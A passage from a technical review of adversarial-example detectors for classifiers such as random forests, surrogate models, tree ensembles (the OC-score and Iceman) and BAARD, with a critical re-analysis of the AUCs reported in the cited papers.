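Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System*, used a random forest to check ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers. They trained both models on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in a hundred categories. ResNet-34 classified 77.47% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The forest, from scikit-learn, was much less accurate, so the detector accepts an image if the network's label is among the forest's k most probable categories, and flags it otherwise. With k = 3, the detector would flag a picture of a stop sign if the network called it "speed limit 70" and the forest's top three categories were "stop", "roundabout" and "no entry".

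Their attacker knows the network, its training data, and that a detector exists, but not what the detector is. All four attacks therefore targeted only ResNet-34, as they would if the attacker didn't know there was a detector.

They chose a forest because attacks on ResNet-34 also fooled two other networks. DeepFool left ResNet-34 with 25.78% accuracy, VGG16 with 24.79% and DenseNet with 24.84%. Such complete transfer is surprising because DeepFool makes the smallest change it can. It also conflicts with Monteiro and colleagues' results, where a second network usually still gave the right answer. The accuracy of the forest and of a k-nearest-neighbours classifier barely changed under any of the four attacks.

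The AUCs for the forest were:

| Attack | Reported success on ResNet-34 | AUC, k = 1 | AUC, k = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.007 | 65.75% | 0.8662 | 0.9417 |
| DeepFool | 99.92% | 0.9757 | 0.7417 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.64% | 0.9821 | 0.8350 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 98.83% | 0.9649 | 0.8604 |

On DeepFool, the LID and Mahalanobis detectors scored only 0.52 and 0.62 in the same comparison. Alkhowaiter and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms detectors based on the network's activations, but the forest's AUCs are hard to reconcile with its accuracy.

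### How well could the forest do?

The forest's list needs 22 labels to contain the correct one for about 77% of test images. If the forest does equally well on the images that the network classifies correctly, the detector's false alarm rate would be about 23%, because it would flag every such image whose correct label is missing from the list. The rate would be lower if the same images tend to be easy for both models.

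The length of the list also limits the detection rate. When the list contains the correct label, its other 21 labels are among the 99 possible wrong ones. If an attack produced a random wrong label, that label would be on the list about 21% of the time (21/99), and the detector would miss the attack. The detection rate would then be about 79%.

Real attacks should evade the detector more often than random labels would, because networks and forests both tend to confuse similar categories. The paper's results on the network's natural mistakes suggest this. With k = 14, counting flagged mistakes as correct decisions raised the system's accuracy from 60.08% to 70.14%. If both percentages refer to the whole test set, the network misclassified 22.5% of the images and the detector flagged fewer than half of those mistakes, about 10% of all images. That would mean more than half of the network's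 wrong labels were among the forest's top 14, compared with about 14% of random labels.

A detector that only answers yes or no has a simple AUC. Let D be its detection rate and F its false alarm rate. In a random pair of one adversarial and one clean image, the adversarial one scores higher with probability D(1 − F), and the two tie with probability DF + (1 − D)(1 − F). Counting each tie as half gives

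AUC = (1 + D − F)/2.

With D = 0.79 and F = 0.23, the AUC is 0.78. The reported AUC for DeepFool at k = 22 is slightly lower, at 0.74, but the other three are higher. The FGSM AUC of 0.94 requires D − F to be 0.88, so the detector would have to catch at least 88% of attacks even if it raised no false alarms. That is possible only if FGSM's wrong labels fall outside the forest's list more often than random labels would.

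The results for k = 1 are harder to explain. An AUC of 0.9757 means that D − F is about 0.95, so the false alarm rate can't exceed 4.9%. The forest's first choice would therefore have to be right on at least 95% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. There are 7,747 such images, so the forest's top-1 accuracy over the whole test set would have to be at least 74%, almost as high as its accuracy with 22 guesses.

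Alkhowaiter and colleagues show the forest's top-1 accuracy only as a point on a curve, but another experiment suggests that it is far lower. In *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), no classical model exceeded 41.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. That experiment used a smaller training set and limited the depth of the forest's trees, so it is only a rough guide. But suppose the CIFAR-100 forest did reach 41%, and the network correctly classified every image that the forest got right. The detector would still flag 1 − 0.41/0.7747, or 47%, of the clean images that the network got right. Even if it caught every attack, its AUC would be about 0.76. At a top-1 accuracy of 25%, the false alarm rate would be at least 68% and the AUC at most 0.66.

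### Which clean images did the AUC count?

The choice of clean images probably explains the high scores. Alkhowaiter and colleagues sorted the test set into images that the network already misclassified, images that the attack succeeded in altering, and images that the network classified correctly even after the attack. They counted only the last group as clean and left the first out of the AUC.

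With a DeepFool success rate of 99.92%, about six of the 7,747 correctly classified images would remain as clean examples, compared with about 105 for Carlini-Wagner and 91 for PGD. A false alarm rate measured on six images is almost useless for predicting the rate in ordinary use, particularly when the attack failed on all six. The paper's figures also conflict, because a network with 25.78% accuracy under DeepFool would leave about 2,600 images. The AUC could then be right only if the forest's first choice were correct on more than 95% of those images.

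FGSM provides the best evidence because it left at least 2,600 clean images under either calculation. It is also the only attack for which k = 1 gave a lower AUC than k = 22. A longer list cannot raise the detection rate, so the rate at k = 1 must be at least the 88% required at k = 22. Given that minimum and the AUC of 0.8662, the false alarm rate at k = 1 is between 15% and 27%. Alkhowaiter and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to the large number of images that the attack failed to change.

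The paper's description of the AUC adds to the doubt. Taken literally, the AUC compares clean images that the system correctly accepted with adversarial images that it correctly flagged. This would leave out every mistake and always give an AUC of 1, so the actual calculation must have differed.

The shortage of clean images also affects how the system chooses k. Alkhowaiter and colleagues assign a benefit to each kind of correct decision and a penalty to each kind of mistake, then pick the k with the lowest total penalty. The penalties for missing an attack and for a false alarm are 0.8 and 0.1 for autonomous driving, and 0.3 and 0.4 for healthcare. Yet the method chose k = 1 for all four applications they considered whenever the attack was DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or PGD, because with so few clean images, false alarms added almost nothing to the total. The system's reported accuracy on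 these attacks was about 90%. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, flagging every image would have scored about 99%.

The mismatch is worse for ViT-B_16, a more accurate network (92.58% on the same data). Against FGSM, the AUC was 0.789 with k = 1 and 0.895 with k = 40. A list of 40 labels lets about 40% of random wrong labels through, so the detection rate should be about 60%, but an AUC of 0.895 requires at least 79%.

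### Surrogates that imitate the network

As a next step, Alkhowaiter and colleagues propose giving the forest features from the network. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*. They trained classical models, which they call surrogates, to reproduce a network's labels, so that the surrogates would agree with the network on clean images, including those it misclassifies. They used logistic regression, an SVM, k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent.

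They used three rules to flag an image:

- **Different label:** the surrogate and the network choose different categories.
- **Probability distance:** the absolute differences between the two models' category probabilities add up to more than a threshold. If the network gives "frog" 0.9 and "ship" 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 1.4 out of a possible 2.
- **Low confidence:** the surrogate's probability for its own first choice is below a threshold.

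The last rule doesn't require the models to disagree. The thresholds were set for a 5% false alarm rate on the training data, and the surrogates were then combined by requiring a minimum number of votes. The surrogates' settings were chosen by grid search, so the results don't show how well default settings would work.

On simple images, surrogates could work from the pixels. For one MNIST network, k-nearest neighbours alone detected 98.5% of successful attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, k-nearest neighbours and an SVM together detected 88.9%, with 6.5% false alarms. K-nearest neighbours matches pictures by content, which helps with this task but not with detecting attacks directly from raw pixels.

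On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on pixels were too inaccurate to use. Feldsar and colleagues instead gave them the inputs to the network's final layer, reduced to 64 principal components. These surrogates no longer provide an independent opinion, because the attack has already altered what they receive. The detection rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Different label | Probability distance | Low confidence | Label and confidence combined |
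|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 83.6% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 83.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 83.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 81.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 56.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 22.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 4.1% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 4.7% |

Comparing labels works fairly well on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool examples, which lie close to the network's decision boundary, probably because the surrogate's boundary is slightly different and leaves many of them in the correct class. PGD pushes the activations much further into the wrong class, so the surrogate usually makes the same mistake as the network. The low-confidence rule catches these examples, perhaps because their activations are unlike anything in the surrogate's training data.

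The perfect scores apply to very large changes. A budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and 0.3 is almost ten times. The results for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are a better guide to attacks that are hard to see.

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 98.26% for the combined detector, but this appears to be a misprint for 93.26%. The lower figure matches the average over the seven attack families and reproduces both summary scores that the paper calculates from the detection and false alarm rates.

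Feldsar and colleagues used examples of all the attacks to choose which surrogates to combine. When they used only Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, FGSM or JSMA examples, all three rules had difficulty detecting BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10. So although the surrogates can be trained without adversarial examples, choosing the best combination still depends on having examples of the right attacks.

### An attacker who knows about the surrogates

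Feldsar and colleagues also tested an informed attacker. This attacker had the network and knew the types of surrogate, their settings and the target false alarm rate, but didn't have the trained surrogates or their training data. The attacker therefore trained copies of the surrogates on similar data, using a larger set of handwritten characters for MNIST and another set of photographs for CIFAR-10.

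Trees and nearest neighbours provide no gradient, so the attack used particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidate changes at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far. The attack searched for a change that would fool the network and also evade the attacker's copies of the surrogates. The table compares the detection rate on these examples with the average over the earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector.

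| Rule | MNIST, unaware | MNIST, informed | CIFAR-10, unaware | CIFAR-10, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different label | 91.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 69.3% |
| Probability distance | 92.0% | 16.8% | 87.9% | 51.5% |
| Low confidence | 89.1% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Feldsar and colleagues conclude that detection doesn't drop significantly, but the probability-distance rule fails on MNIST. They explain that its thresholds were so loose that an image could pass even when the network and a surrogate gave it different labels. The different-label rule caught 80% of the same MNIST images.

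The smaller differences are uncertain. The detection rates for informed attacks are all consistent with a sample of 101 images, which would give a standard error of four to five percentage points for most of them. The earlier attacks also used different methods, so the comparison changes both the attack method and whether the attack targets the surrogates. A fair baseline would be the same particle swarm attack without the part that targets the surrogates, but the paper gives no detection rate for that.

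The low-confidence rule's result on MNIST may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. An image passed only if the surrogates classified it with an average confidence of about 99.97%. The attack averaged 10,000 queries per image, compared with 51 when it only had to fool the network, and still didn't get close to that threshold. An attacker could build closer copies of the surrogates using the original training data, which is public for both image sets. A more efficient search might also do better.

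### Attacks made for one model can fool another

Alkhowaiter and colleagues base their design on the hypothesis that most classical models are immune to adversarial attacks because they don't use a neural network's structure. As evidence, they report that the forest's accuracy stayed almost the same on images made to fool ResNet-34. Those attacks therefore didn't transfer to that forest, but other experiments have found substantial transfer to classical models.

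*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) used FGSM and PGD to attack the network VGG16 on CIFAR-10, then tested the altered images on k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a linear SVM and a kernel SVM. These classifiers received histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in small blocks of the picture. The accuracy of these classifiers and a shallow neural network fell by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value, so a classifier that started at 50% would end between about 42% and 20%. The attacks may transfer more easily to classifiers that use edge features than to those that use raw pixels, because edge features depend on the differences between neighbouring pixels.

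The robustness of a random forest trained on raw pixels depends heavily on the dataset. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* attacked a logistic regression and tested the altered images on a random forest. With ε = 0.01, the forest kept about 40.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at most a point below its clean accuracy. On MNIST, the same ε cut accuracy from 94.3% to 28.8%.

The black areas of MNIST images probably explain the difference. A tree that separates black pixels from slightly brighter ones can place its threshold just above 0, and a change of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, is enough to cross it. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) found that ordinary boosted trees for MNIST digits placed many thresholds close to 0 or 1. Photographs have a wider spread of values, so fewer pixels lie within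 0.01 of a threshold.

Transfer also occurs with other kinds of data. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested an SVM and seven neural networks on ballot images. Error rates on attacks transferred between the SVM and the networks ranged from 71.4% to 94.4%, although these figures may include images that the models would have misclassified without the attack. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on credit card transactions and reported that 94% of the adversarial examples also fooled a random forest. Transfer likely occurs because models trained on similar data tend to divide the inputs in similar ways, which is the explanation *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives for transfer from a network to a forest.

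A detector that compares two models' labels misses a transferred attack only when both models make the same mistake. If an attack makes the network label a ship "frog" and the forest label it "truck", the models disagree and the detector flags the image. Two models can be wrong in many different ways when there are a hundred categories, but when there are only two, such as "fraud" and "legitimate", they always agree when both are wrong. If 94% of attacks on a fraud model also fool the forest that checks it, comparing their labels will catch only about 6% of the attacks.

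### Attacks made for the classical model itself

A classifier is robust on an input if no change within the perturbation budget can alter the label it assigns. Attacks made for a different model show only whether those particular changes alter the label. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* makes this distinction about its own forest, which it tested only with such transferred attacks.

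For a binary linear model, Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation gives the exact worst case. The label is safe from changes of up to ε in each input feature if the score is further from zero than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, attacks with ε = 0.05 on MNIST reduced logistic regression to 31.9% accuracy and a linear SVM to 10.7%.

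Attacking a tree-based model requires a method that doesn't use the model's gradients. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compares attacks on models that detect intrusions in CICIDS2017, a collection of network traffic. One attack, HopSkipJump, uses only the model's predicted label. It alternates between searching for the decision boundary and estimating which way the boundary faces. Another, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring the change in the model's score. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

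| Target | FGSM | JSMA | ZOO | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 98.4% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 39.8% |
| SVM | 97.9% | 98.4% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 99.7% |
| Decision tree | not applicable | not applicable | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | not applicable | not applicable | 13.7% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| XGBoost | not applicable | not applicable | 22.0% | 87.9% | 97.7% |
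| Small neural network | 99.5% | 98.7% | 2.3% | 65.1% | 76.6% |

The boundary attack and HopSkipJump fooled all three tree-based models more often than they fooled the neural network. Zhang and colleagues call logistic regression the most robust model, yet JSMA fooled it 98.4% of the time. This is partly because FGSM and ZOO could change each feature by at most 0.05, whereas the other attacks in the table were limited to a total change of 1, which they could concentrate in a few features.

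ZOO's low success rate against forests and boosted trees doesn't show that they are robust. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) examined this problem on four security datasets in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so a small test change usually has no effect and ZOO estimates a gradient of zero. Square Attack avoids this by making larger random changes and keeping those that bring the model closer to an error. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the maximum change allowed per feature increases from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

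| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing web addresses | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
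| NF-ToN-IoT device traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT device traffic | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, Square Attack lowered XGBoost's average accuracy to 36%, while ZOO had no effect, even with ten times as many steps. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore make XGBoost look robust. The forest held up much better than XGBoost on phishing but worse on UNSW-NB15, so neither type of model is reliably safer. Each result comes from a single run on 300 inputs or fewer, and the attacks could produce combinations of features that no real connection would have.

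An attack that fails never proves robustness, because a better one might succeed. Andriushchenko and Hein avoided this problem by calculating the worst case for boosted trees. The calculation is easiest for stumps, which are trees with a single test. The model adds up the stumps' scores, and each stump depends on one feature, so the attacker's best choice for one feature doesn't affect the best choice for another. For an input x with true label y, either 1 or −1, the lowest margin the attacker can reach is

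G(x, y) = Σₖ min_{|δₖ| ≤ ε} Σₛ y·fₛ(xₖ + δₖ),

where the inner sum covers the stumps that test feature k. The input is robust if G is above zero. Suppose three stumps each add 1 if their pixel is above 0.5 and subtract 1 otherwise, and the pixels are 0.52, 0.90 and 0.51. The total is 3. With ε = 0.03, an attacker can push two of the pixels below 0.5, which lowers the total to −1 and changes the label.

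In larger trees, a path contains several tests, so the exact calculation can no longer treat each feature separately and needs a much slower solver. Andriushchenko and Hein ran this calculation on trees of depth 4 for several two-category tasks. They also developed a training method that limits the worst-case error. Each table cell gives the clean error followed by the exact worst-case error.

| Task | ε | Ordinary boosted trees | Trees trained for robustness |
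|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Sandals and trainers | 0.1 | 1.7% / 99.8% | 3.6% / 8.0% |
| Breast cancer records | 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Speed signs, 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 14.2% / 31.4% | 13.8% / 20.9% |
| Speed sign 100 and roadworks sign | 8/255 | 0.9% / 6.0% | 2.6% / 4.7% |

Ordinary boosted trees can therefore be extremely fragile, although they did much better on the roadworks task with its smaller budget. The training method makes them far more robust, but not accurate enough to check a network on photographs. When classifying images into all ten CIFAR-10 categories, the robust trees misclassified 58.5% of clean images. A detector that compared their labels with an accurate network's would flag more than half of its clean inputs.

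### Getting past the forest without fooling it

Alkhowaiter and colleagues expect their detector to have a good chance even against an attacker who knows about the forest, because most image attacks need gradients and a forest has none. They say they haven't tested this. However, the attacker may not need to change the forest's output.

With k = 22, the forest's list for a clean picture usually contains the correct label and 21 wrong ones. An attacker can train a similar forest on the public CIFAR-100 data, get its list for the picture, and choose one of the wrong labels. A targeted attack such as Carlini-Wagner can then make ResNet-34 predict that label, using only the network's gradients. The defence relies on the forest barely reacting to changes designed to fool the network, but this also means that the chosen label should still be on the forest's list, and the detector will accept the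 image.

With k = 1, the attacker has fewer options but can use the forest's mistakes. If the forest classifies a clean picture of a ship as a truck, the attacker can alter the picture so that the network also classifies it as a truck. The detector accepts the altered picture, although it would have flagged the original because the network correctly classified it as a ship.

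## Detection in tabular data, network traffic and tree ensembles

Random forests and boosted trees are often used for tabular data, such as transactions, sensor readings and summaries of network connections. The target model is then a classical classifier, so the whole system can work without a neural network. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) showed in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that both types of tree model still need protection.

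### How a table row differs from an image

An image contains thousands of numbers, all measuring brightness. A record of an electric car's charging session might have six features of different kinds: energy, fee, charging time, session time, charging speed and connector type. Connector type is a category, so it can't change by a small amount. People also can't judge by looking at the record whether a change is too small to notice. Researchers usually rescale each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and limit the change on that scale. If session times range from 0 to 24 hours, a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about 14 minutes.

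Features in a row must also be consistent with each other. *NetDiffuser* (2026) contrasts images, where an attack only has to be imperceptible, with network data, where it must also obey the rules of the domain. Suppose a network flow, which summarises one connection, has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average packet size of 500 bytes. An image attack applied to this row might raise the packet count to 10.4 and the average size to 520. Two lines of code would catch the altered row, because a packet count must be a whole number and 10.4 × 520 is 5,408, not 5,000.

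Such a record is also harmless if the defender calculates the features from the traffic, because the attacker can change only the traffic. A detector tested on impossible records may therefore have a high detection rate for attacks that nobody could carry out. A real attacker might pad or delay packets, which changes several features together and keeps them arithmetically consistent. The detector then has to rely on combinations of feature values that are possible but rare, such as a very long connection that carries almost no data.

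Classical classifiers can miss a broken rule. A tree tests one feature at a time, and the mismatch above involves three. Adding the feature "bytes minus packets times average size", which is close to zero for every real flow, would let a tree detect the mismatch in one or two splits. Differences between neighbouring pixels help with images for the same reason.

### The OC-score: comparing lists of leaves

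A tree ensemble already reduces each row to a short description, the leaf that the row reaches in each tree. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, use this list, which they call the output configuration (OC), to detect attacks. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the ensemble and store the leaf lists of those it classifies correctly, separately for each class.
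2. Run the new input x through the ensemble and record its predicted class ŷ and its leaf list.
3. Count the trees in which its leaf differs from that of each stored example of class ŷ.
4. Take the smallest count as the score, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

With M trees, and lₘ(x) as the leaf that x reaches in tree m, the score is

OC-score(x) = min_r Σₘ 1[lₘ(x) ≠ lₘ(r)],

where r runs over the stored examples of class ŷ. This is a nearest-neighbour search with k = 1, using leaves in place of the original features.

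For example, a fraud model might have five trees and three stored examples of legitimate transactions. It receives two new transactions, one legitimate and one fraudulent. The fraudulent one reached leaves 4, 1, 3, 2 and 4 before an attacker altered it. The alteration changed its leaf in the first, second and fourth trees, so the model now classifies it as legitimate by three votes to two.

| Transaction | Leaves in trees 1 to 5 | Mismatches with the clean input | Mismatches with the altered fraud |
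|---|---|---|---|
| Stored example A | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Stored example B | 1, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stored example C | 2, 2, 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| New clean input | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 | – | – |
| New altered fraud | 1, 3, 3, 1, 4 | – | – |

The clean input scores 1 and the altered fraud scores 4, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Restricting the search to the predicted class matters because the altered fraud still shares two leaves with its original, so a stored fraud with the original's leaf list would be only three mismatches away.

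The method works only if altered inputs reach combinations of leaves that ordinary inputs don't. On a set of 20,600 California housing records with eight features, an ensemble of eight trees has 385,214 possible combinations, so those records can reach only a small fraction of them. Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2023), prove that inputs with unusual combinations have higher scores on average, but they assume that adversarial examples are such inputs. The evidence for this assumption comes from the 2022 paper, in which Devos, Meert and Davis altered 100 examples adversarially, then altered the same examples at random, changing the same number of features by the same maximum amount. The adversarial changes moved the examples to different leaves in many more trees. The difference was smaller on data with few features, where a random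 change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

### How well the OC-score detects attacks

The 2023 paper tested the score on eight two-class datasets with 8 to 784 features, including house prices, forest cover, particle physics, web spam and two pairs of image categories. The targets were XGBoost, scikit-learn's random forest and GROOT, a method for training forests that resist attacks. Each had 50 to 100 trees. Every test set contained 2,000 clean inputs and 2,000 adversarial ones, 500 from each of four attacks.

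Two of the attacks, Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method and the approximate search LT-attack, look for the smallest change that alters the label, so the model usually misclassifies their examples with low confidence. The other two, Veritas and Cube, usually produce confident errors. Veritas pushes the model's output as far as it can within a set budget, and Cube keeps random changes that move the prediction toward the wrong label.

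Devos and colleagues compared the OC-score with four other detectors. Ambiguity is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability for one class, so it is highest when the model is undecided. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows as outliers if a few splits separate them from the rest. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of the data around a row with the density around its neighbours. Both outlier detectors used scikit-learn's default settings. ML-LOO sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the effect on the prediction varies between features. The table gives average AUCs for attacks that produce low-confidence and high-confidence errors.

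| Detector | XGBoost, low | XGBoost, high | Random forest, low | Random forest, high | GROOT, low | GROOT, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LOF | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

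Ambiguity beats the OC-score on low-confidence errors for all three targets, and it needs only the model's probability. But an attacker can defeat it by pushing inputs further past the decision boundary, much as BIM defeated a threshold on the gap between a network's top two scores. In an extreme case from the 2022 paper, on a small set of speech sounds, average ambiguity was 0.017 for clean inputs and 0.68 for the closest adversarial ones. When the attacker could make changes five times the typical minimum, the adversarial average fell to 0.008, so the attacked inputs looked more normal than the clean ones.

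The outlier detectors do badly because the altered rows are hardly outliers. In the 2022 tests, the median change needed to fool XGBoost was between 0.14% and 3.2% of a feature's range, depending on the dataset. LOF is better at detecting attacks on GROOT because GROOT forces the attacker to make larger changes.

The OC-score also has an advantage over detectors that use the feature values directly, because it can't identify adversarial examples just by their impossible fractions. A row with 10.4 packets reaches the same leaves as a row with 10 unless some tree has a threshold between the two. The score could still benefit from impossible combinations of features, since the attacks limited only the largest change to any one feature. The attackers were also unaware of the detector, so none of the four attacks tried to keep the OC-score low, although three used the full structure of the trees.

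Scoring an input took less than 0.2 milliseconds on six of the eight datasets. Scoring time grows with the number of trees and stored examples, but on the forest cover data, keeping only 10% of the examples cut it by 97% and barely affected the AUC. Setting up the detector is also fast. In the 2022 paper, encoding the forest cover examples took about four seconds, compared with 55 minutes to build LOF. Choosing the threshold may be difficult in practice, according to the paper.

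Braun, Cohen and Rokach (2025) also use the structure of the trees to detect attacks, but they train a detector on a new representation based on that structure. In *Adversarial evasion attacks detection for tree-based ensembles*, they report significantly higher detection rates than for detectors trained on the original features.

### The OC-score on network and vehicle traffic

Two later studies tested the OC-score on intrusion detectors, which label traffic "attack" or "benign", and got less consistent results. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani) compared the OC-score with GROOT and with the paper's own detector, Iceman. Half of the test inputs were adversarial.

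| Data | Target | GROOT | OC-score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS (network) | XGBoost, 50 trees | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 (connected devices) | XGBoost, 25 trees | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| HCRL Survival Analysis (car) | Random forest, 50 trees | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIC-IoV-2024 (car) | Random forest, 25 trees | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

These accuracies appear to measure whether the final label, "attack" or "benign", was right. GROOT is a robust classifier and outputs only this label. For the other two methods, the figures should be close to detection accuracy if the system reverses the label of each flagged input, because the original models made almost no mistakes on unaltered traffic.

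On APA-DDoS, the OC-score probably flagged nothing. The system using it labelled all the real attacks correctly but only 33% of the benign traffic. Having no detector would give exactly this result if the unaltered half contained equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, and every adversarial example was a benign flow altered to look like an attack. The paper's count of 7,552 false alarms before Iceman, from roughly 7,000 adversarial examples, supports this reading. If so, the altered flows must have produced leaf lists much like those of real attacks, and the central assumption of the OC-score failed on this data.

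The number of trees may explain the failure on CIC-IoV-2024. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used the same dataset with a forest of 254 trees instead of 25, and the OC-score made no errors. With more trees, an attacker has to change more leaves to reverse the vote, and the resulting list of leaves is less likely to match a stored one. The attacks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forest size.

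The larger ensembles made the detector too slow for a car. It took 6.3 milliseconds per message on CIC-IoV-2024 and 31.5 on a second dataset, while a high-speed vehicle network can deliver a message every 0.112 milliseconds. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani replaced the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary leaf lists and reproduces unusual ones poorly. It took less than 0.08 milliseconds and was about as accurate, but it reintroduces a neural network as the detector.

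Iceman is faster than the OC-score and does not use a neural network. Before deployment, a verification tool called VoTE searches around each known example for every region where a small change would alter the model's label. Iceman stores these regions as ranges of feature values and flags new inputs that fall in or near them. The search took between 33 and 155 minutes per dataset. Iceman's near-perfect results may be partly because VoTE also generated some of the test attacks.

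### BAARD: three tests against the training data

The OC-score works only for tree ensembles. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *BAARD*, designed a detector for any classifier that returns class probabilities. They borrowed the idea from chemistry, where researchers reject a model's prediction for a compound that differs too much from those it was trained on. BAARD gives each input three scores:

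- **Applicability** asks whether every feature is in the normal range for the predicted class. The score is the largest value of |x − μ|/σ over all features, where μ and σ are the class's mean and standard deviation for that feature. A fee of 85 in a class with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 gives 3.5.
- **Reliability** asks whether similar training examples support the prediction. The score is the average distance to the k nearest examples of the predicted class.
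- **Decidability** asks whether the model's confidence fits the neighbourhood. It uses the nearest examples of any class. If the model's probabilities for the predicted class average 0.95 among these neighbours, with a standard deviation of 0.05, an input with a probability of 0.60 scores 7.

BAARD combines the scores with a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial examples. It therefore needs some adversarial examples in advance, even though each test uses only ordinary training data.

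The last two tests use the angle between two rows, treated as vectors from the origin, as the distance between them. This is a drawback for tabular data because doubling every value in a row produces a new row at distance zero from the original. The first test may catch such a change, but only if it moves some feature outside its usual range.

Chang and colleagues tested BAARD on an SVM and a decision tree, both with default settings. They attacked the SVM with PGD at a low and a high budget, and the tree with a method that follows its branches to find a small change that alters the label.

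| Data | Target and attack | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | SVM, low budget | 0.965 | 87.0% |
| Banknotes | SVM, high budget | 1.000 | 100% |
| Banknotes | Decision tree | 0.959 | 89.9% |
| Breast cancer | SVM, low budget | 0.777 | 21.8% |
| Breast cancer | SVM, high budget | 0.520 | 7.6% |
| Breast cancer | Decision tree | 0.968 | 85.8% |

The only competing detector that could run on these targets takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. BAARD had a higher AUC than this detector in four of the six cases.

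The breast cancer results for the SVM are poor, and they get worse as the changes get larger. One possible reason is that a large change moves a benign tumour's record into the region of real malignant ones, or the reverse, and all three tests would then pass it. It is also unclear whether such a record is still an adversarial example, because its true class may have changed. A person can check the true class of a photograph by looking at it, but not that of a row of cell measurements.

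### Transferred attacks on charging stations and a clean room

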